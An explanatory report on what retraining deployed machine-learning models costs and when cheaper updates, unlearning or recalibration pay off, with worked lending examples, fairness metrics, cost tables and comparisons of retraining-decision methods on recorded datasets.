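# The cost of retraining deployed machine-learning models, and how well incremental and unlearning-based updates replace it

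## What it means to retrain a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past data instead of following hand-written rules. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and card companies use them to flag suspicious payments. A model's training data come from a particular period, and the organisation that uses the model usually has to change it later. The standard way to do this is retraining, which means running the training procedure again on the data the organisation now wants the model to reflect. Retraining takes computing and energy. It also takes the time of experts who collect and clean the data and put the new model into service (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025, *When to retrain a machine learning model*). Researchers have therefore proposed several kinds of update that need fewer resources, but it is still unclear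 how much accuracy and fairness a model keeps after them.

### Training and deployment

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, built a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Dasari used about 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018 through LendingClub, an American lending company. Each record holds 16 features, which are facts available on the day the loan began, and a label, which is the eventual outcome. Dasari left later facts out of the features because they can reveal the outcome.

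The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With features x₁ to xₖ, weights w₁ to wₖ and constant b, the probability of repayment is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

The weights and the constant are the model's parameters. Training means finding values for them that give a low loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty for a classifier is −log p when the borrower repaid and −log(1 − p) when the borrower defaulted. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying, that borrower adds 0.11 to the loss if they repaid and 2.30 if they defaulted, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. The training program starts from arbitrary parameters, works out which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats.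 One pass through all the training records is an epoch, and training usually runs for several. Neural networks can have billions of parameters, but they are trained the same way.

A model is deployed when the lender starts using it on real applicants. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.8, and approves everyone whose p is higher. Many companies then leave the parameters unchanged until they train a replacement. The replacement takes time to train and install, and the old model stays in use until then.

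### What prompts an update

The most common reason to update is drift, a change over time in the data that a model meets. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, a 2025 paper on software that estimates what students know, gives compact definitions. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Our lender meets it when it starts advertising to students: younger people apply, but a person with a given income and given debts repays as reliably as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself. In a recession, applicants with the same income and the same debts default more often, and the old weights are simply wrong. (There is also label shift, where the overall share of defaulters changes but defaulters look much as they always did.)

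Drift can happen at different speeds. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives examples from lending: a sudden change after a new regulation, a slow one as credit habits evolve, a recurring one with the seasons, and a gradual one over an economic cycle.

A lender can often detect covariate shift from loan applications alone, whereas fixing concept drift typically requires labelled data and is costly, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026). For loans, the labels arrive only as borrowers repay or default.

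A change in a model's inputs does not always reduce its performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud classifier on the earliest 60% of a public set of card transactions and split the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 transactions. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later windows, yet the classifier showed no significant loss of performance in any of them. Ozechi also found that the fraud labels did not help a second classifier tell early transactions from late ones, as they should have if P(Y|X) had changed. In an independent study of the same dataset, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, while the classifier's performance declined inconsistently or not at all. Sample size is probably part of the explanation, since a significance test on tens of thousands of records detects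 very small changes. A team that retrained whenever such a test found a shift would have retrained the fraud classifier unnecessarily.

Requests to delete data can arise even when a model is working well. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains, or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims and some scientific research.

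A record is easy to delete from a database, but it has already shaped the parameters of any model trained on it. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, explains that each record's contribution to a complex model is diffuse, so one generally cannot identify the parameters that belong to a particular person. Where the GDPR applies to the model itself, CNIL recommends that the organisation consider retraining unless the burden would be disproportionate. The organisation may handle several requests in one periodic run, with one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases. The European Data Protection Board (2024) says that, after unlawful processing, national authorities may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. When judging whether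 erasing the whole dataset or model is proportionate, an authority may take into account that retraining could repair the fault.

Finally, fairness rules can change after deployment. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) cites 2023 guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which stressed that automated hiring tools should avoid disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for a protected group even if the tool never uses group membership. Companies that had optimized their hiring models only for accuracy then had to re-evaluate them.

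American lending rules have recently moved the other way. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, with effect from 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October to overturn the change. State law still applies. A note by the law firm Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, cites New Jersey's own disparate-impact rules and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A national lender may have to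 meet requirements that differ between states and change within a year.

### The range of responses

The cheapest option is to keep the model. The lender's only cost is then the staleness cost, the loss from continuing to use an outdated model, which was close to zero for the fraud classifier above.

Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities to match observed frequencies and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and 8% do, the lender can raise every predicted risk by changing the constant b. This is quick and needs few new labels. But it keeps applicants in the same order, so it cannot help when the model now ranks the wrong people as safe. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) shows this limit in a detector for attacks on an industrial testbed. Recalibration kept false alarms low on later data, but the detector could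 no longer find most of the attacks, which the paper reports as indirect evidence of concept drift.

The lender can also retrain a small component and hold the rest fixed. Huang and colleagues place a preprocessor in front of a finished classifier to transform each applicant's features. Training changes only the preprocessor, to minimise λ × (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) × (fairness loss). The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts relative to fairness.

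An incremental update changes the whole model, but it starts from the existing parameters and continues training on new data. Dasari's version makes one small update to the model after every new record. Training further on new data alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

Machine unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if chosen training records, the forget set, had never been used to train it, while keeping what it learned from the remaining records, the retained set. Exact methods give the same result as retraining without the forget set, and approximate methods only come close.

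Full retraining starts from newly initialized parameters and trains on all the data the model's operator now wants to include. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes full-history retraining, which uses all available data, from sliding-window retraining, which uses only the most recent records. It also separates periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from retraining triggered by a drift detector.

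People use the word "retraining" loosely. Regol and colleagues use it for both training from scratch and further training of the old model, while Afdideh and colleagues define it as updating an existing model on newer or additional data. A company that reports retraining its model every week may be doing either. The ordering by cost is also only approximate. Refitting a small regression model takes seconds, and the expensive part is gathering new labels, which recalibration also needs.

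### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 10% of applicants given a 10% risk of default do default. A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive decision, here a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to using it as the standard for fairness. A lender could close the gap by approving well-qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor would leave a gap.

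Two alternative fairness criteria take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, meaning equal true positive rates. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between those rates. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates, the shares of defaulters who get approved. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. Calibration within each group does not guarantee equalized odds.

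An invented example shows why accuracy is not enough. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would default. The lender replaces its model, and the decisions change as follows.

| Model | Group | Repayers approved (of 60) | Defaulters approved (of 40) | Accuracy | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A | 48 | 8 | 80% | 56% | 80% | 20% |
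| Old | B | 45 | 5 | 80% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| New | A | 54 | 14 | 80% | 68% | 90% | 35% |
| New | B | 42 | 2 | 80% | 44% | 70% | 5% |

Accuracy is 80% in every row because the new model's gains and mistakes cancel. It approves six more good borrowers and six more bad ones in group A, and refuses three more of each in group B. The demographic parity gap grows from 6 to 24 percentage points and the equal opportunity gap from 5 to 20. The equalized odds gap, which *FairBalance* (2021) measures as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, grows from 6.25 to 25 points. Hardt and colleagues also mention the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares approval rates as a ratio. Group B's approval rate was 89% of group A's under the old model and is 65% under the new one. A team that checked only accuracy, even separately for each group, would have missed these changes.

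Fairness drift is a change in such gaps over time in a model already in use. It is harder to measure than the table suggests, because a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Why full retraining is the reference

Researchers usually test a cheaper update by comparing it with a model fully retrained on the same data. For deletion, full retraining is the standard almost by definition, because a model trained from scratch without a record cannot have learned anything from it. For new data, training from scratch gives old and new records the same weight in the loss, which avoids the forgetting that incremental updates risk. The comparison is also fair because the organisation could have retrained the model in full.

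A retrained model is not necessarily accurate. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, explain why with a model fitted to five years of data in which the outcome becomes steadily more common. If defaults rise from 4% to 8% over those years, the model will predict about 6% on average, which matches the middle of the period, so it is already out of date when it is deployed.

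Besides the fraud classifier, Ozechi trained an isolation forest on the card data. This kind of detector needs no fraud labels and flags payments that are easy to separate from the rest. Ozechi then trained four more from scratch, each on one of the later windows, and scored them all by F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right. The original detector fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. The best retrained detector scored 0.30 in the first window and 0.22 in the last, so retraining helped a little throughout but did not stop the decline. The test puts retraining at some disadvantage, since each new detector had only about a sixth as much data as the original. Fraud also became rarer, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector.

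Full retraining doesn't guarantee fairness either. The training loss is an average over all applicants, so if group B supplies few of the records, mistakes about group B add little to it. Huang and colleagues note that models can inherit the biases of past human decisions in their data, and retraining on the same records will reproduce those biases. Either model in the table could result from full retraining, and accuracy gives a lender no basis for choosing between them.

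## What measurements and company reports say retraining costs

A company that retrains a model pays for computing, energy and expert time, and Regol and colleagues add that a new version generally brings a higher risk. They give no amounts for any of these, either in their research or in a post about it from the payments company behind Cash App, where three of them work. Their method needs the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of wrong predictions, and they leave each user to estimate that ratio. They also have an interest in the subject, since they are promoting a way to retrain less.

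### How to estimate the computing

Computing is the easiest item to estimate. For a neural network, the number of arithmetic operations in one full retraining is roughly

C ≈ k × n × E × p

where n is the number of training examples, E the number of epochs and p the number of parameters. The constant k is usually about 6, because the network needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Dividing C by the speed of the machine gives the time, and multiplying by the hourly rent gives the cost. Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, give the example of a 10-hour training run on one large Amazon cloud machine, which costs $370.

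Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, are not trained in epochs, but the computation they need also rises with the number of examples. A team that tries 20 combinations of settings to find the best one needs about 20 training runs.

Retraining costs more as a company keeps more past data, because n grows. Suppose our lender collects the same number of loans every month and retrains monthly on all of them. After five years, the 60th run costs 60 times as much as the first, and the 60 runs together have processed 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 months of data. Training only on the newest month each time would have processed 60 months of data. A sliding window would fall between these totals, because it stops n from growing.

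Under this formula, deletion requests are also expensive. If one borrower in a million asks the lender to delete a record, n barely changes, so retraining without that record costs almost as much as the original training.

### Small models on tabular data

Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, break down retraining costs in unusual detail. They used data from Stuart, a delivery company, to forecast demand in 15-minute slots for 32 areas of London, with a separate random forest for each. They replayed the data from August 2019 to March 2021 under several retraining schedules. Each training run used the latest 180 days of data and took about 3.5 minutes on a rented machine that cost $1.624 an hour. Industry engineers told them that testing a newly trained model takes about three minutes and checking an automatic retraining alert takes about one.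 Hu and colleagues valued this time at $64.75 an hour, based on London salaries.

| When the company retrains | Staff cost per year | Computing cost per year | Forecast error (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | $38,081 | $1,114 | 23.0 |
| When a statistical test finds a change in the errors | $9,301 | $207 | 25.4 |
| When the error passes 30 | $10,272 | $230 | 28.6 |
| Every six months | $194 | $5 | 30.5 |

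The staff costs in the table are Hu and colleagues' monthly figures multiplied by 12. Without any retraining, the error was 42.4. Hu and colleagues proposed the statistical test in the second row.

Computing makes up less than 3% of the total in every row. Retraining one area's model once costs about 10 cents in computing, about as much as five seconds of the engineer's time. The three minutes per test is an estimate, and a company with better automation might need less. But even at ten seconds per test, staff would cost about $2,100 a year under daily retraining, almost twice as much as the computing.

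Computing for 32 areas costs $1,114 a year, which is hardly prohibitive, although Hu and colleagues call daily retraining too expensive for any platform business. Their point is stronger for a platform with thousands of forecasts, because staff and computing costs both rise in proportion to the number of areas. For 3,000 areas, staff time would cost about $3.6 million a year and computing about $104,000.

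Electricity costs even less. For *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, a team led from Delft University of Technology trained random forests to predict disk and computing-job failures from public Backblaze, Alibaba and Google records. The team measured the energy used for training, including the search for good settings, on one desktop-class machine. The table compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm, using the best detector for each dataset.

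| Model | Schedule | Period measured | Energy on schedule | Energy with detector | Scheduled retraining, estimate for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk failures (Backblaze) | Monthly | 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 0.004 kWh |
| Job failures (Alibaba) | Weekly | 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 0.6 kWh |
| Job failures (Google) | Daily | 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 3.1 kWh |

At an assumed price of $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year of daily retraining would cost less than a dollar. The disk model needed the least energy, although its Backblaze dataset was by far the largest, with about 7 million records. Only 0.05% of those records were failures, and the team kept ten healthy records for each failure, so n in the formula was small.

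Running the detector took under 4% of the total energy. The choice of detector mattered more. On the Google data, two detectors raised so many alarms that they led to higher energy use than the daily schedule. On the Alibaba data, one detector found no drift, so the model was not updated and ended up at least 4% worse at ranking failures above non-failures.

How much a method saves also depends on what it replaces. Majidi and colleagues tested their own tool, which stores old models and reuses them when the data resemble an earlier season. On five time-series datasets, it cut the time and cost of maintenance to about an eighth of what scheduled retraining needed, but it saved only 12% compared with triggered retraining.

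### How often companies retrain

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with engineers who run models in production. Some retrained hourly and others every few months, and one organisation used different intervals for different models. One team retrained every day so that a fault could not last longer than a day. Another team's runs took three to four hours, and it started each one as soon as the last finished. Nobody described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval.

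*Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) tested retraining a failure-prediction model every 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 days. Retraining every three days worked about as well as retraining daily, but precision dropped significantly at intervals of five days or more, so the team chose three days.

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) reports that retailers usually update their daily sales forecasts once a week. Zanotti trained ten kinds of model on two large retail datasets and varied the retraining interval from the shortest in common use to a full year. For most models, the error of the point forecasts rose by less than 5% even without any retraining during the test year, which meant one training run instead of the 52 needed for weekly retraining. However, forecasts of the range in which sales would fall got worse on the daily data as the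 interval grew. Zanotti left two of the ten models out of the tests on the daily dataset because training them took too much computing.

### Recommender systems and large language models

Meta runs some of the largest recommender systems, which choose the posts, adverts or products each user sees. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company allocates hardware to its training jobs. On a typical day, Meta starts about 25,000 training-job attempts for about 660 types of production model. A system called LEAP predicts how fast each job would run on each type of hardware and recommends the cheapest option. In the first half of 2026, it made recommendations for jobs that used 77 million GPU-hours, equivalent to nearly 18,000 GPUs running continuously over that period. LEAP can handle only about half of the fleet's training, measured by cost.

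These figures show the scale of training but not what a single retraining costs. Askari and colleagues do not say how many of the jobs train recommenders, or how many retrain an existing model instead of training a new one. They estimate that LEAP, which they built, saves about 3% of training costs.

A recommender typically stores separate parameters for each user and item, and one training example uses only a few of them. So p in the formula should count only the parameters an example uses, and the retraining cost depends mainly on how many clicks and views the model is trained on.

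For large language models, computing can account for most of the cost of retraining. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as an example. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters that trains once through 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. On a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $37 an hour, as in Majidi and colleagues' example, that would take 167,000 machine-hours and cost about $6.2 million. Continuing to train the same model on 10 billion new tokens would cost about $6,200. A company with its own hardware would pay a different price, but the full training run would still cost about a thousand times as much as the update.

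Some operators therefore avoid retraining altogether. One engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* ran a customer-support chatbot based on a language model. Adding filters to the chatbot worked better than trying to retrain the model to give the right answers, but the engineers then had to maintain the filters as well.

### Labels, validation and release

Labels are free for some models. Stuart learns the true demand in each area by the end of the day, and Meta records the speed of every job that LEAP predicted. Our lender's labels are also free, but they arrive slowly.

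For other models, people have to produce the labels. The Delft team notes that in some failure-prediction systems, engineers must find the root cause of each failure to label it correctly, which takes a significant part of their time. If a company needs 2,000 new labels and an engineer needs five minutes for each, the labels would cost about $10,800 at the hourly rate that Hu and colleagues used. That is more than the cost of a year of staff time in the second row of their table.

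Validating a retrained model can require waiting for new data. Askari and colleagues retrain LEAP every night on about 750,000 job attempts from the previous 30 days. An earlier internal evaluation had tested the model on jobs from its own training period, which overstated its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They now test each version on the following day's jobs. Over 30 nights, the share of jobs for which LEAP's prediction was within 20% of the true speed ranged from 73.5% to 80.6%, so a model that is more accurate than another on one day can be less accurate the next. A lender has the same problem but must wait longer for labels, and it also needs enough cases in each group to check for fairness.

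Companies then release new versions carefully. Askari and colleagues can switch LEAP on or off for one type of model at a time, and they save every version separately. If LEAP fails to produce a recommendation, Meta's scheduler places the job as it would have without LEAP. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* kept old versions of their models as fallbacks. These precautions require monitoring, and respondents to a survey of 91 people for *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) mentioned the extra work of learning, integrating, configuring and managing monitoring tools.

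A new version can still fail. The expected cost is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it causes before someone notices and restores the old version. If 2% of releases fail and each failure costs $50,000 (both numbers are invented), the expected cost is $1,000 per release, or $52,000 a year on a weekly schedule. Cheaper updates may increase the yearly cost by encouraging more frequent releases. Regol and colleagues mention this risk but do not quantify it, and Hu and colleagues leave it out of their cost estimate. Neither team includes the cost of the time of legal or risk staff who may have to approve a new version.

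### The evidence behind "resource intensive"

Papers that propose cheaper updates often begin by stating that retraining is expensive. Huang and colleagues, who designed the fairness preprocessor, write that retraining a deployed model "can be resource intensive," citing two works.

In *Cost-Efficient Continuous Edge Learning for Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2022), Jia, Zhou and colleagues studied small models that run on devices with limited power and need periodic retraining as the data drift. Their framework decides which new data to accept, when to transmit them, and how much computing to use on the device and in the cloud. They tested it with incremental retraining, in simulations driven by recorded data.

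The other is from *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020), a method for updating a model after someone adds or removes a small part of its training data. During the original training, it saves the parameters and the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error) at every step. After the data change, it repeats the training but estimates most of the gradients from the saved ones instead of recomputing them from all the data.

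Wu and colleagues changed up to 1% of the training data and compared DeltaGrad's running time with that of full retraining. For logistic regression, the simple classifier in the lending example, DeltaGrad was up to 6.5 times faster on a text dataset with about 20,000 training records and up to 1.6 times faster on a physics dataset with about 11 million. For a small neural network, it was about 1.4 times faster. The two methods were almost equally accurate in every case.

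The measurements cover running time on one machine, not money or energy. The method also needs extra storage, which would be about 1.6 terabytes for a network with 20 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps, if each saved number takes four bytes.

Both works support the claim that retraining uses computing resources that a better method can save. Neither shows what retraining a deployed model costs a company, and neither covers labels, validation or staff.

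### A hypothetical ledger

How much money an update saves by using less computing depends on computing's share of the retraining cost. In the hypothetical cost breakdown below, a full retraining costs $10,000, of which 40% is computing, and the update needs a tenth of the computing.

| Item | Full retraining | Cheaper update |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and energy | $4,000 | $400 |
| Collecting and labelling data | $2,500 | $2,500 |
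| Engineers' time | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Validation and approval | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Staged release and monitoring | $500 | $500 |
| Expected cost of a failed version | $300 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$6,400** |

The tenfold reduction in computing lowers the total cost by 36%. In general, if computing makes up a share s of the cost and the update cuts computing by a factor of g, the total falls by s × (1 − 1/g). An update that needed no computing could save only 40% here. DeltaGrad's measured speed-ups of 6.5 and 1.4 times would save 34% and 11%, respectively.

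Under daily retraining in London, where computing is about 2.8% of the total cost, cutting the computing cost tenfold would save about 2.6% of the total. For a language model with 95% of its cost in computing, the same cut would save 85%. Deletion requests need no new labels, so the labeling cost in the second row does not apply and the same cut saves 48%.

The other rows stay the same because a new version needs testing, approval and monitoring however the company produced it. A company may also want to check occasionally that its cheap updates still match a full retraining. Paying for the computing of one full retraining after every ten updates adds $400 to each update and reduces the saving in the ledger from 36% to 32%.

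## When retraining is worth its cost, tested on recorded data

Whether $10,000 is too much to pay for a retraining depends on what the old model's mistakes would cost in the meantime. Regol and colleagues put both costs into one sum. They divide time into periods, such as months, and in each period the operator either retrains the model or keeps it. The total cost over T periods is

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (error rate in period 1 + … + error rate in period T)

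The error rate is the share of predictions that the model in use gets wrong. The cost ratio, α, is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

Suppose our lender makes 2,000 decisions a month and a wrong one costs $50 on average (both numbers are invented). If every decision in a month were wrong, the lender would lose $100,000, so the $10,000 retraining in the ledger above has an α of 0.10. It pays for itself if, for example, it lowers the error rate by two percentage points for five months. In their post for Cash App, Regol and colleagues describe α as the dollar value of one percentage point of accuracy. That is a different quantity, $1,000 for this lender, and using it in the formula would give wrong answers.

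### A six-month example

Suppose the lender's model has an error rate of 0.20 in the month it is trained, and the rate rises by 0.04 with each further month of use. The lender starts with a model trained in month 0 and plans for months 1 to 6. The table gives the lowest possible total for each number of retrainings, at three values of α.

| Retrainings | Sum of error rates | Total at α = 0.10 | Total at α = 0.064 | Total at α = 0.03 |
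|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.40 | **1.60** | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.62 | **1.51** | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.58 | **1.38** |

At α = 0.10, retraining twice is best, for instance in months 3 and 5. The total cost is 1.60, or $160,000, of which $20,000 is for retraining.

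The other two columns show cheaper updates, assuming they work as well as full retraining. The ledger's update, which saved only on computing, cost $6,400, so its α is 0.064. The lender would then update three times and pay $151,200, about 5% less. An update with an α of 0.03 costs $3,000, and the lender would do one every month for a total of $138,000. But the ledger's items other than computing came to $6,000, so a $3,000 update would also have to save on labels, staff time or validation.

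The update doesn't have to match full retraining exactly. Six monthly updates at α = 0.03 cost 0.22 less than two full retrainings, so they break even if each one adds about 0.037 of error in its month (0.22 divided by 6), nearly a fifth of the fresh model's error rate. If each update starts from the last and inherits its extra error, the total over six months is 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 times the extra error of one update, and the break-even point falls to about 0.010 per update.

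Over longer horizons, if the error rate rises by d per period, retraining every k periods adds about α/k + d(k − 1)/2 per period to the cost of an always-fresh model. This added cost is lowest when k = √(2α/d), which is 2.2 months for α = 0.10 and d = 0.04. If retraining costs four times as much, the best interval doubles.

The totals near the best choice are close together, so the lender's estimate of α need not be exact. If the true value is 0.10 and the lender uses 0.05, it retrains three times and its total is 1.62 instead of 1.60. Larger errors matter more, especially overestimates. With an estimate of 0.02, the lender retrains every month and its total is an eighth higher than necessary, while with 0.50 it never retrains and its total is over a quarter higher. Regol and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave their method deliberately wrong values of α on a dataset of game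 reviews. The total cost rose by more than 1% only when the value was far off, and overestimates raised it more than underestimates.

Without drift, retraining helps only because the model can learn from more data, and the benefit runs out quickly. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that a model retrained at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes at most twice as many errors, on average, as one retrained at every step. For 1,024 steps, that means 10 retrainings. The model used in each stretch between retrainings has learned from more data than a constantly retrained model had during the previous stretch, so its error rate is no higher. Each stretch is twice as long as the previous one, so the errors at most double. The proof requires that the data distribution never changes, that some rule the model could learn predicts perfectly,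 and that more data never make the model worse. The paper also proves that, without prior knowledge of the environment, no schedule can come close to the best one in every environment.

### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also give a formula for ruling out retraining without any forecasting. Let L be the largest difference that one period of training age makes to the error rate. Their bound on the best number of retrainings, r*, is

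r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

In the example, T is 6 and L is 0.04. At α = 0.03 the formula gives an upper bound of 6 − √0.75 = 5.13, so the lender should need at most five retrainings. In the table, however, six retrainings cost less than five (1.38 against 1.39), so the bound is slightly wrong here.

The fault is in the last step of the proof in their May 2025 preprint. The proof first shows that going from r to r + 1 retrainings lowers the sum of error rates by at most L(T − r)². This is correct: the extra retraining replaces a model that is at most T − r periods older, for at most T − r periods, and each period of age adds at most L. Another retraining therefore cannot pay once L(T − r)² is below α, which happens once r is *greater* than T − √(α/L). The preprint turns this inequality round and concludes that r* is smaller than that value. What the argument supports is

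r* ≤ T + 1 − √(α/L)

which gives 6.13 in the example and so allows six.

In the example, the original formula holds whenever α is at least 0.04, because the best number of retrainings is then well below the limit. It fails only when retraining costs very little, which is the case that matters for low-cost updates. Both the original and corrected formulas are also loose. Retraining stops being worthwhile in the example once α passes 0.48, but the original formula rules it out only above 1.00 and the corrected one only above 1.44. On one of Regol and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the best schedule no longer included retraining once α reached about 0.5, but their formula guaranteed this only above 0.96.

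### Three ways to decide

The example assumes that the lender knows how fast the error rate will rise. In practice, someone has to detect, estimate or forecast the rise.

Drift-triggered retraining relies on a detector. A widely used one, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values, such as the model's errors, and compares the older part with the newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change, and the operator retrains. The operator can make the test stricter or looser, but the test does not use α, so a company that pays $100 for a retraining and one that pays $100,000 would get the same signals from the same data and settings.

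Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, take the second approach with a method called CARA. It estimates the staleness cost from labelled data that have just arrived. For each new case q that needs a prediction, the estimate is

staleness(q) = average over recent labelled cases x of [similarity of q and x × the old model's loss on x]

Errors on cases unlike q get little weight. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agent whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the old model makes new mistakes, but its users won't notice them, so retraining would be wasted. CARA then subtracts the same estimate made with the model's original training data, because customers may have started asking about houses that were always hard to price, which a retrained model would price no better.

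The simplest version of CARA retrains when this difference passes a threshold. A second version retrains when the sum of the differences since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third retrains at a fixed interval. Each version uses past data to find the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost, then keeps that value even if the drift speeds up.

Regol and colleagues forecast instead. Their Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster, or UPF, works as follows.

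1. Collect the error rates of past models on the data of later periods. Seven past periods give 21 of these.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an error rate from the period of training, the period of use, the gap between them, and how far the average features moved between the two latest datasets.
3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution between 0 and 1, since the forecast is uncertain. This covers models that do not exist yet as well as the current one.
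4. Work out the distribution of the total cost to the end of the horizon if the operator retrains now, and again if the operator waits. Both calculations assume that later decisions will follow the same rule.
5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.
6. Add the newly measured error rates to the record and repeat the procedure in the next period.

Using the 95th percentile makes the rule cautious, because it compares the bad outcomes each choice could have instead of the likely ones. In a separate comparison on six datasets, this version had lower costs than a median-based version on all but the electricity data, where the median did slightly better. The largest gain was about 4%, so most of the method's value comes from the forecast.

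### Results on the electricity data

Regol and colleagues tested the methods by replaying five real-world datasets and two synthetic ones. They cut each dataset into consecutive blocks, used seven as history, and used the methods to decide whether to retrain in each of the next eight. For comparison, they computed an oracle, the lowest-cost retraining schedule possible if every future error rate were known.

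The electricity dataset asks whether the price of power in New South Wales will rise or fall. The table shows averages over the trials.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, strict | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| ADWIN, loose | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
| CARA, threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
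| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Oracle | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

At α = 0.9, UPF's cost is almost as low as the oracle's and 0.09 lower than CARA's, but this lead is not evidence of better decisions. CARA and the oracle never retrained, so both kept the initial model for all eight periods and should have had the same cost. Their costs still differ by 0.10, possibly because they were run on different samples of data. The left half of the table does show that drift triggers are expensive when the cost of retraining is high, since ADWIN retrained once and that cost far more than it saved.

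At α = 0.1, UPF has a real lead over CARA, closing about 60% of the gap between CARA and the oracle. UPF retrained 2.5 times on average, less than half as often as the oracle, while CARA's threshold version hardly ever retrained. ADWIN also beat CARA, even though it ignores the retraining cost, because an unnecessary retraining does little harm when that cost is low.

### Results on other datasets

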